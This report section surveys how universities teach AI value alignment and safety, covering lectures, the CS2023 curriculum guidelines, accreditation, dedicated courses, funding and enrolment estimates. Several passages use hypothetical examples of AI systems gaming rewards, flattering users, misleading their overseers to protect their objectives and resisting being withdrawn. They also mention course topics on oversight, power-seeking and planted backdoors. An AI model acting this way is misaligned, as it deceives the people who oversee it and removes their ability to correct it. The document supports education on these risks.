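Both studies addressed other questions, and neither counted how often introductory courses cover value alignment, so there is no published figure. A researcher could produce one by sampling universities at random, asking lecturers for their reading lists and slides, and recording whether the readings or lectures included an argument about wrong objectives.

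### Machine learning as a second route into AI

Many students come to AI through a course on machine learning or deep learning, where Russell and Norvig's book is a less natural choice. *Comparative Analysis Vision of Worldwide AI Courses* (Xia, Li and Li, 2024) compared undergraduate AI programmes at leading universities in nine countries. Machine learning was the most widely offered course, at 16 of 29 institutions, followed by language processing and computer vision at eight each. The study relied on course names from university websites, so it may have missed machine learning taught in courses with other titles. It also counted courses on offer, which gives little indication of how many students took them.

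Berkeley's course descriptions show why a student might prefer this route. The machine learning course's *Syllabus* describes the general AI course as covering classical approaches such as search, planning and games, and the deep learning course as covering recent network designs. A student who wants to understand chatbots has good reason to choose deep learning, and could finish a degree without reading the Berkeley professor's textbook.

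UC San Diego's *Students Get an Intro to AI in First AI Major Class* reports that more than 100 undergraduates took the first course in the university's new AI major. According to UC San Diego, the course follows no particular text, and its suggested free references include Poole and Mackworth's book but not Russell and Norvig's.

Students on the machine learning route often encounter "alignment", in the sense of post-training, in graded work. Stanford's *Course Description & Logistics* (2026), for a course on reinforcement learning, lists assignments that include the basics of training from human feedback. *CME 295 Final Exam* (Amidi and Amidi, 2025), also from Stanford, gave one point for knowing that a reward model takes a prompt and a response as input. It gave two points for a question on the purpose of the Bradley–Terry formulation, which turns the scores of two answers into a probability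 that one is preferred over the other.

A student could answer both questions correctly without considering whether raters prefer what is good for them. But these students did have to recall and apply what they learned, which is more than the Carnegie Mellon schedule required before the final exam. The procedural side of alignment has formulas to remember and code to run, so it is easier to grade with the usual assignments and exams than an argument about what a capable machine might do with a wrong objective.

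### Alignment lectures in other courses

Some lecturers in more specialised subjects use value alignment to explain why a technique exists. *Inverse RL* (Toussaint, 2024), a lecture in a robot learning course at the Technical University of Berlin, opens with value alignment and Russell's *Human Compatible*, then covers inverse reinforcement learning and learning from preferences, which are meant to help with alignment.

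A lecture at the Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology, a college that focuses on teaching, covers assistance games and the off-switch problem (Rose-Hulman, 2024). The slides start with a robot that learns by silently watching someone make coffee, then move to a game in which the person has a reason to teach it. The lecture includes much of the content of sections 16.7 and 18.2.

Alignment is also taught in computer security. Li's *Week 15* allots 30 minutes to alignment challenges and 25 to value alignment and specification, in a class of about two and a half hours. In 2021, a guest speaker in Grinnell College's AI course argued for alignment research (Grinnell College, *CSC 261*, 2026).

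One of the most detailed of these lectures is Ammanabrolu's *Agent Safety, Security, and Society*, from a deep reinforcement learning course at UC San Diego. Ammanabrolu tells students that AI systems will outperform most people at most cognitive tasks by the end of the decade. He defines value alignment as an agent's actions being measurably close to those of a person who holds certain values. This is easy to test on ordinary tasks, where a person can show what they would do. The definition is less useful for the systems he forecasts, because a machine that outperforms people will take actions that no person would have thought of, leaving no human action for comparison.

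Ammanabrolu explains why alignment is hard by separating what the designer wants, the reward function the designer writes, and the behaviour that results from optimising it. Suppose a company wants its travel assistant to arrange trips that customers enjoy, but rewards it for completed bookings, and the assistant learns to pester people until they book. The reward differs from what the company wants, which Prince and LaCroix call a failure of outer alignment. If the assistant instead learned to make bookings that customers cancel a minute later, it would also be exploiting a difference between the reward as the company understood it and the reward as written. Ammanabrolu also asks whose values the designer has in mind.

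Since nobody can write down every rule, designers may try to learn the reward from people's preferences. Ammanabrolu also describes, with some irony, avoiding the problem by rewarding only what is easy to check, such as mathematics, code and games, and ignoring messy humans. Such rewards avoid the errors of human raters, but using them is a return to the standard model.

Ammanabrolu then reverses an assumption of assistance games. In the paperclip game, Harriet knows the objective and Robbie has to work it out. Ammanabrolu points to companion chatbots that companies optimise for engagement. The chatbot has a reward that the user can't see, and it knows a great deal about the user, who can't easily check whether it is doing what they want.

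Much of the rest is about oversight. People can check every output and the reasons for it, but only while they understand the work. A model might help by criticising its own answers in terms a person can follow. That fails if the model flatters its users or pretends to share their goals, and the critique itself might be too hard to follow. One proposal is to have AI systems debate, with a person rewarding the most useful arguments. Another is to reward systems for seeking human oversight. Here Ammanabrolu differs from Russell and Norvig, who want the machine to ask because it is uncertain. It is hard to decide how large a direct reward for asking should be, a problem Carey also found with rewards for shutting down. The machine ignores people if the reward is too small and keeps asking them instead of working if it is too large.

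Ammanabrolu's earlier version of the lecture, *Societal Impacts and Agent Safety*, already had the definition and the material on oversight. The newer version opens with the argument that nobody will use a safety method that reduces capability too much. It also adds an in-class activity and a discussion of constitutional AI, in which a model trains by criticising its own answers against a list of written principles.

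*Intro* (Ammanabrolu, 2026), from the first day of the course, lists introductory AI and basic machine learning among the things students should already know. The lecture on safety therefore mostly reaches people who have already taken an AI course.

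## What curriculum standards and degrees require

Alignment teaching that depends on one lecturer's interest can disappear when someone else takes over, as Stanford's lecture on AI and society did. A requirement would last longer, and it could come from professional societies' curriculum guidelines, a university's degree rules, or the bodies that accredit degrees.

### The guidelines and their force

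The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) published its first guidelines for computer science degrees in 1968, and the IEEE Computer Society joined the work in 1991. The two societies update the guidelines about once a decade. They brought in the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) for the current version, ACM's *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (2024), usually known as CS2023.

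CS2023 divides computer science into 17 areas. Each area can have core topics for every student, further topics for students who study the area in depth, and optional topics. The task force recommends a total of 270 classroom hours for the core topics. It kept these core hours to a minimum, according to ACM's *Executive Summary*.

No university has to follow the CS2023 guidelines, but Eaton and Epstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum*, write that they heavily influence degree requirements worldwide. Both represented AAAI on the task force, so they are hardly neutral. There is clearly interest in the guidelines, since Kumar, Blumenthal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Science Curricula CS2023 Revisited in Light of Generative AI*, report more than 300,000 downloads. However, *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.* found no documentation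 of any university applying the guidelines to its curriculum as a whole. Departments probably take the parts that suit them. The guidelines are better evidence of what a broad committee thinks graduates should know than of what graduates have studied.

### Twelve hours of AI

The 2013 guidelines, CS2013, had no AI in the tier of topics every student had to cover. CS2023 has 12 core hours of AI out of 270, or 4.4%. The change is smaller than it looks, because CS2013 had ten hours of AI in a second tier, which Eaton and Epstein say about 80% of majors had to take. They count 16 hours of AI in CS2023, because they include four that it lists under algorithms and mathematics.

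| Topic | CS2013, second tier | CS2023, every student | CS2023, further hours for AI in depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental issues | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Search | 4 | 2, plus 3 shared | 6 |
| Knowledge representation and reasoning | 3 | 1, plus 1 shared | 2 |
| Machine learning | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Applications and societal impact | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 12, plus 4 shared | 18 |

The three core hours on applications and societal impact are new. Students should work through at least one real application, get an overview of image generators and language models, and survey the effects of AI on society. The survey has six headings: ethics; fairness; trust and explainability; privacy and the use of training data; human autonomy and oversight, together with regulation and law; and sustainability. If a lecturer divides the three hours equally among the application, the models and the survey, each heading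 gets ten minutes. Human oversight, the topic closest to the off-switch problem, shares its ten minutes with regulation and law.

The core hours also don't have to be taught in an AI course. Eaton and Epstein think it may be more realistic for departments to teach search in an algorithms course, probability in mathematics, and machine learning in a final-year project. A department could therefore follow the AI guidelines in full without requiring an introductory AI course or any AI textbook.

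### The closest topics to alignment

The 22-page AI chapter of CS2023, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, contains neither "value alignment" nor "AI safety". But Eric Eaton, who chaired the subcommittee that wrote it, lists safety among its responsible-AI topics in *AI Education*, a summary of his curriculum work. He may think the chapter's broader headings cover safety.

The curriculum could include value alignment under another name. In the core hours on applications, students are supposed to learn "how to deal with underspecified or ill-posed problems". Getting a car to its destination safely is an underspecified problem, and a lecturer could teach Russell and Norvig's whole argument under this heading. But another lecturer could use it to teach students to question a client until the objective is complete, which is a careful use of the standard model. The core topics in machine learning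 also include "unintended consequences", listed on the same line as three kinds of bias.

The other topics a student would need are outside the core. Objective functions and utility are among the topics for students who study AI in depth. Inverse reinforcement learning and the relationship between preferences and utility functions are optional, and "human oversight and control" appears only as an optional topic in robotics. Every student should learn to specify a goal and search for a way to reach it, but even those who study objective functions need not consider what happens when the function is wrong.

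Mathematics is a smaller obstacle. The AI chapter lists calculus as desirable but not required for AI students, so some could not follow the integrals in section 16.7 of Russell and Norvig's book. They do need to know expected value, which is enough for a simpler version. Suppose Robbie thinks there is a 60% chance that the hotel room is worth 30 to Harriet and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Booking at once is worth 18 − 8 = 10 and asking her first is worth 18, the same values as in the version with integrals.

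CS2023 has a separate area called Society, Ethics, and the Profession, with 18 core hours according to the table in *Body of Knowledge*. The topics in ACM's *SEP CS Core* include the effects of AI on wellbeing and politics, facial recognition, policing software, privacy and professional codes. "Safety" appears once, in an item on liability for faulty software. The chapter *Generative AI and the Curriculum* (ACM, 2024) warns about deepfakes, misinformation, plagiarism, biased training data and fabricated output. Students can study all of these problems by looking at what a system produces or how people use it, without asking what objective the system pursues.

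### The committee's reasons

The AI subcommittee left out value alignment, although at least one of its eight members, Peter Norvig, knew of it. The published record doesn't show whether he argued for including it. The record contains the main comments on three drafts, with the subcommittee's replies, and nobody asked for value alignment or AI safety in those comments.

Inverse reinforcement learning is in the guidelines only because one reviewer of the first draft asked for it. ACM's *Version Alpha Revision Report* (2023) records the brief request and the subcommittee's reply that it had added the topic to advanced machine learning. Another reviewer, citing a paper on open problems in cooperative AI, asked for collaboration between people and AI to be included in the unit on fundamental issues. The subcommittee refused because that unit was meant as a broad overview and other units would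 cover collaboration.

Later requests were for teaching hours, which were harder to get. A reviewer of the second draft proposed cutting search to make room for ethical AI. The subcommittee replied in ACM's *Version Beta Revision Report* (2023) that search needed all its hours and that the unit on applications already included ethics. In October 2023 the subcommittee asked AAAI members about a near-final draft. One member called it archaic because nearly everything was now deep learning, others wanted more on ethics, and several wanted constraint satisfaction, a technique used in programs that solve Sudoku or draw up timetables.

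One advocate of including constraint satisfaction pointed out that it had its own chapter in Russell and Norvig's book. The same person searched a database and found 310 journal articles with the term in their titles, compared with 71 for beam search, which was already in the draft. According to ACM's *Gamma Version Revision Report* (2023), the subcommittee added the topic for students who study AI in depth and raised their hours on search from four to six. Some members also wanted more ethics, and the core hours for applications and societal impact rose from two to three, with the extra hour covering both ethics and generative models.

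These exchanges suggest that value alignment is missing partly because nobody made a case for it. The reports leave out minor comments, so somebody may have asked briefly. But the subcommittee responded to specific requests, and value alignment also has its own sections in Russell and Norvig's book, so a similar argument might at least have made it an optional topic.

Adding the topic to the core would have been more difficult. Eaton and Epstein explain that the subcommittee kept the core small so that small colleges could teach all of it, and that the guidelines have to last about ten years in a field that changed a great deal during the 18 months of drafting. They describe the result as "admittedly one-size-fits-none". One more hour would have added less than 0.4% to the 270-hour core, but supporters of every other topic could have made the same argument.

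Eaton and Epstein also explain that ethics has no unit of its own because they feared lecturers would confine it to a separate class session, and because they wanted students to see how technical choices cause harm in a particular application. This is a good argument for teaching alignment the same way, but Carnegie Mellon and Wisconsin kept alignment for a separate lecture at the end of term.

### AI majors and minors

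Universities set their own requirements, and the best data on them are for degrees in AI. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* draws on the web pages of 569 American institutions that produced 86% of the country's computer science graduates in 2023. Of these institutions, 249 (44%) had at least one AI programme, such as a major, a minor or a specialisation within another degree. The paper's analysis of requirements covers the 66 majors and 87 minors that had published them in full.

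| Required course | AI majors | AI minors |
|---|---|---|
| General AI | 92% | 78.2% |
| Ethics of AI | 37.9% | 24.1% |

Twenty-five majors and 21 minors require a course on the ethics of AI. Minors have little room for an ethics course because 59 of the 87 specify only one required course, and for most minors that course is general AI.

A course that meets an ethics requirement need not cover alignment. A student could spend a term on biased hiring tools, privacy law and copyright without learning why a machine might resist correction. *About This Course*, the description of a course on alignment, lists idealised models of powerful AI systems for the first half, then training from human feedback, interpretability and ways to supervise systems that are hard to check. The two courses might have no reading in common. The researchers sorted courses into types such as machine learning, robotics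 and responsible or ethical AI, but had no type for safety or alignment, so any required course on AI safety would probably be listed under ethics or "miscellaneous".

The 37.9% figure isn't an upper limit on alignment teaching either, because a general AI course may cover alignment. Wisconsin's introductory course covered it in a lecture on ethics and trust.

The survey also contains little information about ordinary computer science students. Only 104 people graduated with bachelor's degrees in AI in 2023, according to a Stanford report cited in the survey. The number must be growing, since the survey's count of AI majors rose from 62 to 73 between January and April 2026. But most people who study AI at university still do so within another degree, whose requirements the survey did not analyse.

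### Accreditation

Accreditation is voluntary, but it has more force than the guidelines because a degree that fails to meet the criteria can lose it. For 2026–27, *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025) from ABET, the main American accreditor of computing degrees, requires computer science students to cover algorithms, theory, programming languages and software development, but not AI. All accredited computing degrees must also teach security and privacy, the effects of computing on individuals and society, and how to make judgements "based on legal and ethical principles".

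A proposed change to ABET's criteria would have required computer science degrees to include substantial coverage of AI. On 1 February 2025, after reading public comments, the board of CSAB, the society that leads on these criteria, voted not to pursue it. The revisions to the computer science criteria now under discussion don't mention AI.

Degrees with "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" in the title are to get their own criteria. An October 2025 draft included "Ethics and responsible AI" among seven fundamental topics. By July 2026, this had become "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI" in CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026). The final vote was due on 6 November 2026, and the criteria would take effect in autumn 2027 if they passed (CSAB, 2026). A university could teach value alignment under the new wording, but it could also meet the requirement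 with lectures on bias and data protection. ABET's criteria for data science degrees are more specific and already name algorithmic fairness.

Another proposal would add "the responsible use of artificial intelligence" to the tools and skills that every accredited computing degree must teach. CSAB (2026) expects a final decision in autumn 2027. Because the phrase is listed with tools and skills, it seems to refer to students using AI tools in their work, such as checking code that a model has written. This requirement would reach far more students than the criteria for AI degrees, but it is less closely related to the question of what objective to give a machine.

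### Pressure to revise the guidelines

CS2023 was still the current standard in June 2026, according to *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026), a report on two workshops the National University of Singapore held with Google. The next full revision would normally come in the early 2030s. The two chairs of ACM's education board wrote in *CS2023*, an article in Communications of the ACM, that generative AI had made more frequent updates necessary. They also announced a task force on a "Living Curriculum". Kumar and three other designers of CS2023 held a session in February 2026 on what to change in the areas generative AI has affected most.

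This discussion is mostly about how to teach programming when AI can write the code. Participants in the Singapore workshops wanted students to learn to design systems and verify what AI produces. Their report describes the ability to specify intended behaviour precisely, and to check that a program conforms to it, as arguably the most durable technical skill a graduate can have.

That skill is valuable, but it still belongs to the standard model. A proof that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification was what people wanted. A booking agent told to find the cheapest room within a mile of the conference might provably do so and put Harriet in a shared dormitory. If degrees devote more time to specification, lecturers will have a natural place to explain why some objectives can't be specified in full, but the extra teaching could also easily make students more confident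 that full specification is possible.

### The dispute over teaching time

Three core hours cover all of AI's effects on society, so more time on one subject leaves less for another. The sharpest disagreement is between people who would use the time to teach about harms such as bias and loss of privacy and people who would use some of it to teach about the risk of losing control of capable machines.

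One argument for teaching about present harms is that AI systems already evaluate job applications and influence prison sentences, as Eaton and Epstein mention. A graduate may be working on such a system within months, and a mistake there hurts real people. Present harms also suit the way universities teach, because students can take a real dataset, compare the error rates for two groups, and see the effect of changing the model. The AI chapter repeatedly calls for real data, real scenarios and case studies. A lecturer with three hours might reasonably prefer to teach a skill that students can practise rather than an argument about machines they will not build in class.

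Supporters of teaching about loss of control reply that the damage could be much greater and impossible to undo. A company can withdraw a biased hiring tool, though too late for the people it rejected, but nobody could withdraw a machine that had learned to prevent its withdrawal. Supporters add that guidelines meant to last ten years should also prepare students for the systems of that decade. And since bias and privacy are already in the core, they argue, a first hour on alignment might teach students more than another hour on those subjects. This last argument is weak in one respect, because ten minutes on fairness is hardly enough to make further teaching redundant.

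The dispute also comes up in class. *Failure Modes of Teaching AI Safety*, a forum post by someone about to teach an AI safety course for the fourth time, lists ways such a course can go wrong. One is that students ask about sexist and racist algorithms and suggest these matter more than alignment. The teacher responds by presenting bias as a form of misalignment that is already happening, and avoids setting ethics against safety. Most of the problems on the list had not occurred in the teacher's own classes, so the post is better evidence of what teachers worry about than of what students think.

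The proposal works well for some kinds of bias. Suppose 100 qualified men and 100 equally qualified women apply to a company, and its managers hire 30 of the men and 15 of the women. The company trains a model to predict the managers' decisions. A model that predicts them perfectly will get an excellent test score and favour men two to one. The company wanted good employees, but it gave the model the objective of agreeing with its managers. This is the same mistake as rewarding a travel assistant for completed bookings.

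A lecturer can then let the hiring system write to the managers. This lets it increase agreement by changing their minds, for example by leaving out information that might make them doubt its choices. The managers were supposed to catch its mistakes, but misleading them now helps it meet its objective. This takes students from bias to loss of oversight without changing the objective. The second step is essential because the original model only makes predictions and does nothing to stop anyone replacing it.

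Other harms don't fit the proposal. A government that buys a camera system to follow its critics may get exactly what it wants. The government and the people it watches disagree about what the system should do, so even if one calls the system misaligned with those people, a better way of learning preferences won't settle the disagreement. AI's energy use and the ownership of training data aren't mainly problems of wrong objectives either. The hiring lesson could go under "underspecified problems" without adding a core hour, but a lecturer who taught the whole unit this way would have to drop some of what the guidelines now ask for, probably starting with privacy and sustainability.

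## How many universities teach AI safety, and to how many students

Neither the curriculum guidelines nor the accreditors call for teaching value alignment, so a student who wants more than one lecture on it needs a for-credit course mainly about AI safety or alignment. There is no official register of such courses, so any count depends on what universities publish online and how broadly the person counting defines "AI safety".

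At Stanford alone, the definition of AI safety changes the count by about ten courses. A Stanford list of courses on safe and trustworthy AI includes two on robot autonomy, one on feedback control and one on state estimation (working out a vehicle's position and speed from noisy sensor data). These subjects all matter to the safety of a self-driving car, but a student could take all four courses without asking what the car's objective should be, so the count below leaves such courses out.

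### Growth since 2018

Two early courses date from 2018. At Berkeley, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell taught a graduate seminar called "Safety and Control for Artificial General Intelligence". Columbia's "AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy" began with Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, then covered privacy, liability, unemployment and autonomous weapons, and reached technical safety research only near the end. Columbia warned computer science students that the course, unlike most classes in the department, would involve a lot of reading, writing and discussion.

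More universities followed in the 2023–24 academic year. The University of Utah's *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment* (2023) aimed to cover how to get AI systems to do what people want, which is close to the definition of the value alignment problem. Its students compared inverse reinforcement learning with ordinary reinforcement learning and did a research project or a literature review. In early 2024, Roger Grosse taught a graduate course on alignment at the University of Toronto. To his knowledge, it was the fifth time a major university had taught the subject as a regular course, and three of the other four had started within the previous six months.

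Grosse's count was probably a little low. Only one of the four earlier courses he counted was more than six months old, but Berkeley and Columbia had both taught one in 2018, so he must have left one out. He more likely left out Columbia's, because it spent much of the term on law and economics.

Two years later, at least nine universities taught AI safety or alignment in a single academic year. In autumn 2025 there were courses at Stanford (2025), Harvard, Oxford, UC San Diego and Amherst College. In the first half of 2026 there were also courses at UMass Amherst, the University of Tübingen in Germany, IIT Kharagpur (2026) in India, and UC Santa Barbara, whose *AI Alignment* (2026) ran in the winter quarter. Nine is a minimum, because web searches miss courses behind a university login and courses in languages other than English. It isn't strictly comparable with Grosse's five, because he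 counted only major universities and Amherst is a small college. But he included every course he knew of from any year, so the number has grown, though the exact rate is uncertain.

These courses differ in how much they cover alignment. UMass Amherst's *CS 690S* (2026) starts from the observation that machine learning normally takes the objective as given, then looks at how hard it is to specify or learn one. Russell and Norvig make the same criticism of the standard model in their textbook, which has three pages on inverse reinforcement learning. The course spends three of its 24 lectures on that topic and another on cooperation and corrigibility, meaning that a machine accepts correction.

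UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025) has three lectures on watermarks, hidden signals that mark text or images as machine-made, but only one each on post-training and existential threats. Amherst College's *Computer Science 227* (2025) teaches students to state safety properties mathematically and verify that a system has them, which is valuable but requires someone to know which properties to state.

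At least two AI safety courses were running in autumn 2026. UMass Amherst repeated its course (*Computer Science 690S*, 2026) months after the spring version ended. The Fields Institute, a mathematics research centre in Toronto, offers its *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* (2026) in person and online to students from many universities. The course is free for students at the institute's sponsoring and affiliated universities and costs others 500 Canadian dollars. Its topics include formal guarantees of safety, power-seeking and corrigibility. A shared course like this helps students at universities where nobody is ready to teach the subject.

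Most of these universities are in North America. In *Beyond Prompting*, Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) reviewed courses in Japan and elsewhere and described their own at Shibaura Institute of Technology in Tokyo. They found that Japanese universities mostly taught ethics and AI literacy, and that few courses had students test systems for failures. Their review was meant to be illustrative, so it doesn't show how many Japanese universities teach alignment.

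### Entry requirements and class sizes

The table gives what is known about thirteen courses. A dash marks an unknown.

| Course | Level | Preparation | Credit | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia, spring 2018 | Undergraduate | An advanced AI-related course | — | — |
| Utah, autumn 2023 | Graduate | None listed | 3 credits | — |
| Toronto, early 2024 | Graduate | — | — | — |
| Shibaura, 2024 | Graduate, open to exchange undergraduates | Starts from machine learning basics | One semester course | 35 |
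| Stanford CS 120, autumn 2024 | Undergraduate | Optional machine learning recap in week 1 | — | — |
| Princeton COS 598A, spring 2025 | Advanced seminar | — | — | Room for 30 to 50 |
| Carnegie Mellon 15-783, 2025 | Graduate | — | — | — |
| Harvard CS 2881R, autumn 2025 | Graduate, open to undergraduates | Proofs, probability and basic machine learning | — | 65 to 70 |
| Oxford, October 2025 | Lectures for all students, labs for one doctoral programme | Machine learning and Python | Doctoral programme only | — |
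| UC San Diego DSC 291, autumn 2025 | Graduate | — | — | — |
| UMass Amherst, spring 2026 | Graduate | None required, graduate machine learning advised | 3 credits | — |
| Tübingen, summer 2026 | Master's | Prior machine learning helpful | 6 European credit points | — |
| Fields Institute, autumn 2026 | Graduate | None required | Toronto course MAT1510 | At most 60 |

Most of the courses are for graduate students. The University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* (2026), for example, is for master's students in machine learning, computer science or related fields. Several courses have no formal prerequisites but still expect a good deal of preparation. UMass Amherst strongly recommends multivariate calculus, graduate-level machine learning and some familiarity with reinforcement learning, so an undergraduate who has taken only introductory AI could enrol but would probably struggle.

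Harvard's class was the largest whose size is known. Harvard (2025) sent its official evaluation to 65 students, while Rinberg's *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, a post by the head teaching assistant, puts the class at about 70. About half were experienced undergraduates, although Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) describes the course as graduate level.

The debate rules of Princeton's *COS 598A* (2025) give a rough idea of its size. The course held two debates a week on research papers, with three to five students in each, and every student had to take part in two. Over ten weeks, that makes 60 to 100 places, enough for 30 to 50 students. The class may have been smaller if some places went unfilled.

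Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025) is the hardest to classify. It lasted five days, and any Oxford student could attend the morning lectures. Only students in one doctoral programme could join the afternoon labs, where on the first day they studied agents in simple grid worlds that exploit badly specified objectives or learn the wrong goal. They also had to write a 1,500-word report to pass, while other students had no required work.

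### How courses start

A course usually begins with one person who wants to teach it, and that person need not be a professor. Max Lamparth created Stanford's CS 120 while he was a postdoctoral fellow, with three professors advising him (Stanford, *Max Lamparth*). The course schedule lists him as giving most of the lectures (Stanford, 2024). He taught the course again in 2025, but his fellowship has since ended, and a department can easily lose a course that depends on a researcher with a temporary post.

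The person teaching an AI safety course may also work outside computer science. *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* is a forum post with a fifteen-week reading list that includes part of Russell's *Human Compatible*. Technical alignment is the subject of week 14. A philosophy course can explain the case against fixed objectives well, but few computer science students are likely to take it unless it counts towards their degree.

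A lecturer who is willing to teach AI safety but doesn't specialize in it needs teaching material. In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety released Introduction to ML Safety, a free online course that Hendrycks had spent eight months preparing. Reading lists on AI safety already existed, but this course had lectures, written assignments and programming exercises, like an ordinary university course. Its designers hoped that universities would adopt it. They also thought that most existing material was written for readers unusually open to the idea that AI threatens human existence, and would put off many machine learning researchers.

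They therefore started with familiar technical problems. After reviewing deep learning, students learn how engineers analyse accidents in other industries. They then write programs that make models more robust to hostile inputs, detect unusual data, and find hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted. The general case for existential risk comes in the seventh and last section, with an assignment that encourages students to judge the arguments for themselves.

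This order makes the course easier to fit into a machine learning department, but it gives value alignment a small place. The "Alignment" section covers honest models, machines that avoid seeking power, and teaching machines about ethics. Flawed objectives appear in the monitoring section, where one lecture covers how to detect a model that is exploiting an imperfect reward. The designers left out research areas without machine learning experiments, which would rule out the off-switch derivation because it is game theory.

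More recent materials come with help for the teacher. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, offers a free textbook, the AI Safety Atlas, along with guides for discussion leaders and help with designing a curriculum. CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses* lists a master's course at two of France's *écoles normales supérieures* that used the Atlas and consisted of seven two-hour sessions and a project. Lecturers also seem to borrow from each other. IIT Kharagpur's syllabus includes "AI Vulnerabilities: Robustness and Adversaries", the exact title of a lecture in Stanford's course.

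Even with good materials, a course takes a lot of work. Harvard's course had one professor and four teaching assistants for about 70 students. Rinberg writes that he spent a great deal of time on it, and that most project groups came to him because he was the assistant most concerned about AI safety. He doubts it would have worked as well for undergraduates, because it relied on students who wanted to learn and could cope with loose instructions. A university teaching several hundred undergraduates would need clearer assignments and more assistants who knew the subject.

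### Who pays and who objects

Universities pay for most of the teaching through ordinary salaries, but outside money has helped some courses to start. The main outside funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which ran a grant programme for new courses. A mid-career academic could expect roughly $30,000 to $50,000 for summer salary, release from other teaching, graduate assistants or guest speakers. The foundation hoped grantees would teach the course at least three times but did not require it.

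Daniel Brown's course at Utah was one result. Open Philanthropy's *University of Utah — Course on Human-AI Alignment* (2023) records a grant of $31,773 in August 2023. Open Philanthropy also gave $58,141 to Ben Levinstein at the University of Illinois for a course on computer science and philosophy that would include alignment.

However, the programme was not mainly about alignment. Of the 17 entries on its list of past grants, only two have "alignment" in the course title. Most of the others are courses on ethics, the long-term future, or effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The foundation had also said it would have been excited to fund Critch and Russell's seminar, which went ahead without its money. Grants have probably helped a few courses start sooner, but they can't explain most of the growth since 2024.

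Open Philanthropy has closed the programme for the foreseeable future. Grantees had to submit enrolment statistics and student evaluations, so the foundation may well have class sizes that the universities never published.

In a comment on Rinberg's post, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving invited professors and graduate students at research universities to run their own versions of the Harvard course, and offered possible help with administrative costs. Boaz Barak, the professor of the Harvard course, reimbursed students up to about $500 per final project for experiments. With about 23 projects, the total could have reached about $11,500, but most groups spent much less than the limit.

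The company Thinking Machines also gave UC San Diego's students access to a service for training models, which helped make the practical homework possible. UC San Diego says the sponsorship does not influence grading or content.

The clearest objection to these courses is about their links with companies. Barak also works at OpenAI, and another commenter on Rinberg's post saw this as a risk because OpenAI wants to develop systems that can improve themselves, which the commenter considered extremely dangerous. The commenter feared that courses close to AI companies would neglect such dangers and focus on short-term harms that could embarrass the companies.

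Another commenter in the same discussion accepted the company link as long as the instructor tells students that many reasonable people think AI companies behave irresponsibly. This commenter was more worried that computer science departments rarely hire people with strong concerns about AI, who then never get the chance to teach such a course. Neither commenter offered evidence that Harvard's teaching was slanted, though some students there wanted more time to challenge guest speakers. The company link also makes it easier to find speakers who have worked on the largest models. A professor with no ties to industry would be freer to criticise the companies but might know less about what they do.

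### Student-run classes and reading groups

Students at some universities have organised AI safety teaching themselves. UC Berkeley lets undergraduates lead classes for credit, known as DeCals, and the Berkeley AI Safety Student Initiative runs one on the subject. Tan and colleagues describe it as an accessible introduction with readings, written reflections and two or three small projects. It counts as a dedicated course because it carries credit, even though no professor lectures.

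The student group has had more outside support than most professors. Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy, lists a $227,000 grant to the group, about seven times the grant for Utah's course. The money covers research and policy work as well as education. In spring 2023 the group's research programme matched 38 participants with 12 researchers.

UC Berkeley also has a graduate reading group, *AI Interpretability* (2026), in which a limited number of people can earn two units of credit by attending regularly and completing a group project. The others attend without credit.

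Most student-run teaching carries no credit. At MIT, MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group in small sections, with no work outside the weekly meetings. It covers the central ideas of value alignment, including outer and inner alignment, but has no calculations, programming or exam.

Harvard's student group, AISST, expects more background from participants in its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, who should already know about neural networks and reinforcement learning. Past members have mostly been undergraduates, graduate students and postdocs from Harvard. At UC Irvine, AI Safety UCI (2026) describes its programme as a first step towards a career in technical AI safety research.

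The numbers vary widely. *I made an AI safety fellowship what I wish I knew*, by an organiser in Christchurch, New Zealand, reports that about nine people attended each week, mostly computer science students. It took the organisers about 150 hours of work, even though they used existing course materials. CeSIA lists an international programme with 236 participants in more than 30 countries, which is over three times the size of Harvard's class.

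Reading groups can start quickly because they need no approval from a department, and they probably reach people in places where no professor teaches the subject. But people join them in their spare time, often because they are already interested. Some members probably also take a dedicated course, so adding reading group members to course students would count them twice. We would also still learn little about students with no prior interest in the subject.

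### Seats and graduates

To estimate roughly how much the dedicated courses could contribute to what American computer science graduates know, we need the number of courses, their average class size, and the share of places that go to undergraduates.

A low estimate includes only the six American universities known to have taught such a course in 2025–26: Stanford, Harvard, UC San Diego, Amherst College, UMass Amherst and UC Santa Barbara. With 65 students at Harvard and an assumed average of 25 at the other five, the total is 190 places a year. If half go to undergraduates, as at Harvard, 95 undergraduates take a dedicated course each year.

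For a high estimate, suppose web searches miss most courses and the true number is 50, each with 60 students, all undergraduates. Fifty is generous, because doubling every year from Grosse's five in early 2024 would give only 40 courses by early 2027. Sixty students is also generous, since it is the cap on the Fields Institute's course and nearly the size of Harvard's class.

American universities award roughly 110,000 bachelor's degrees a year in computer and information sciences, according to federal education statistics.

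| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| American courses per year | 6 | 50 |
| Places per year | 190 | 3,000 |
| Places taken by undergraduates | 95 | 3,000 |
| Share of 110,000 graduates | 0.09% | 2.7% |

If each student takes only one such course, between one graduate in 1,200 and one in 37 (about 3%) would have taken one. The range is wide because the number of courses is so uncertain. The federal category also includes degrees in information technology and related subjects, but even if a narrower definition of computer science halved the number of graduates, the high estimate would still be only about 5%.

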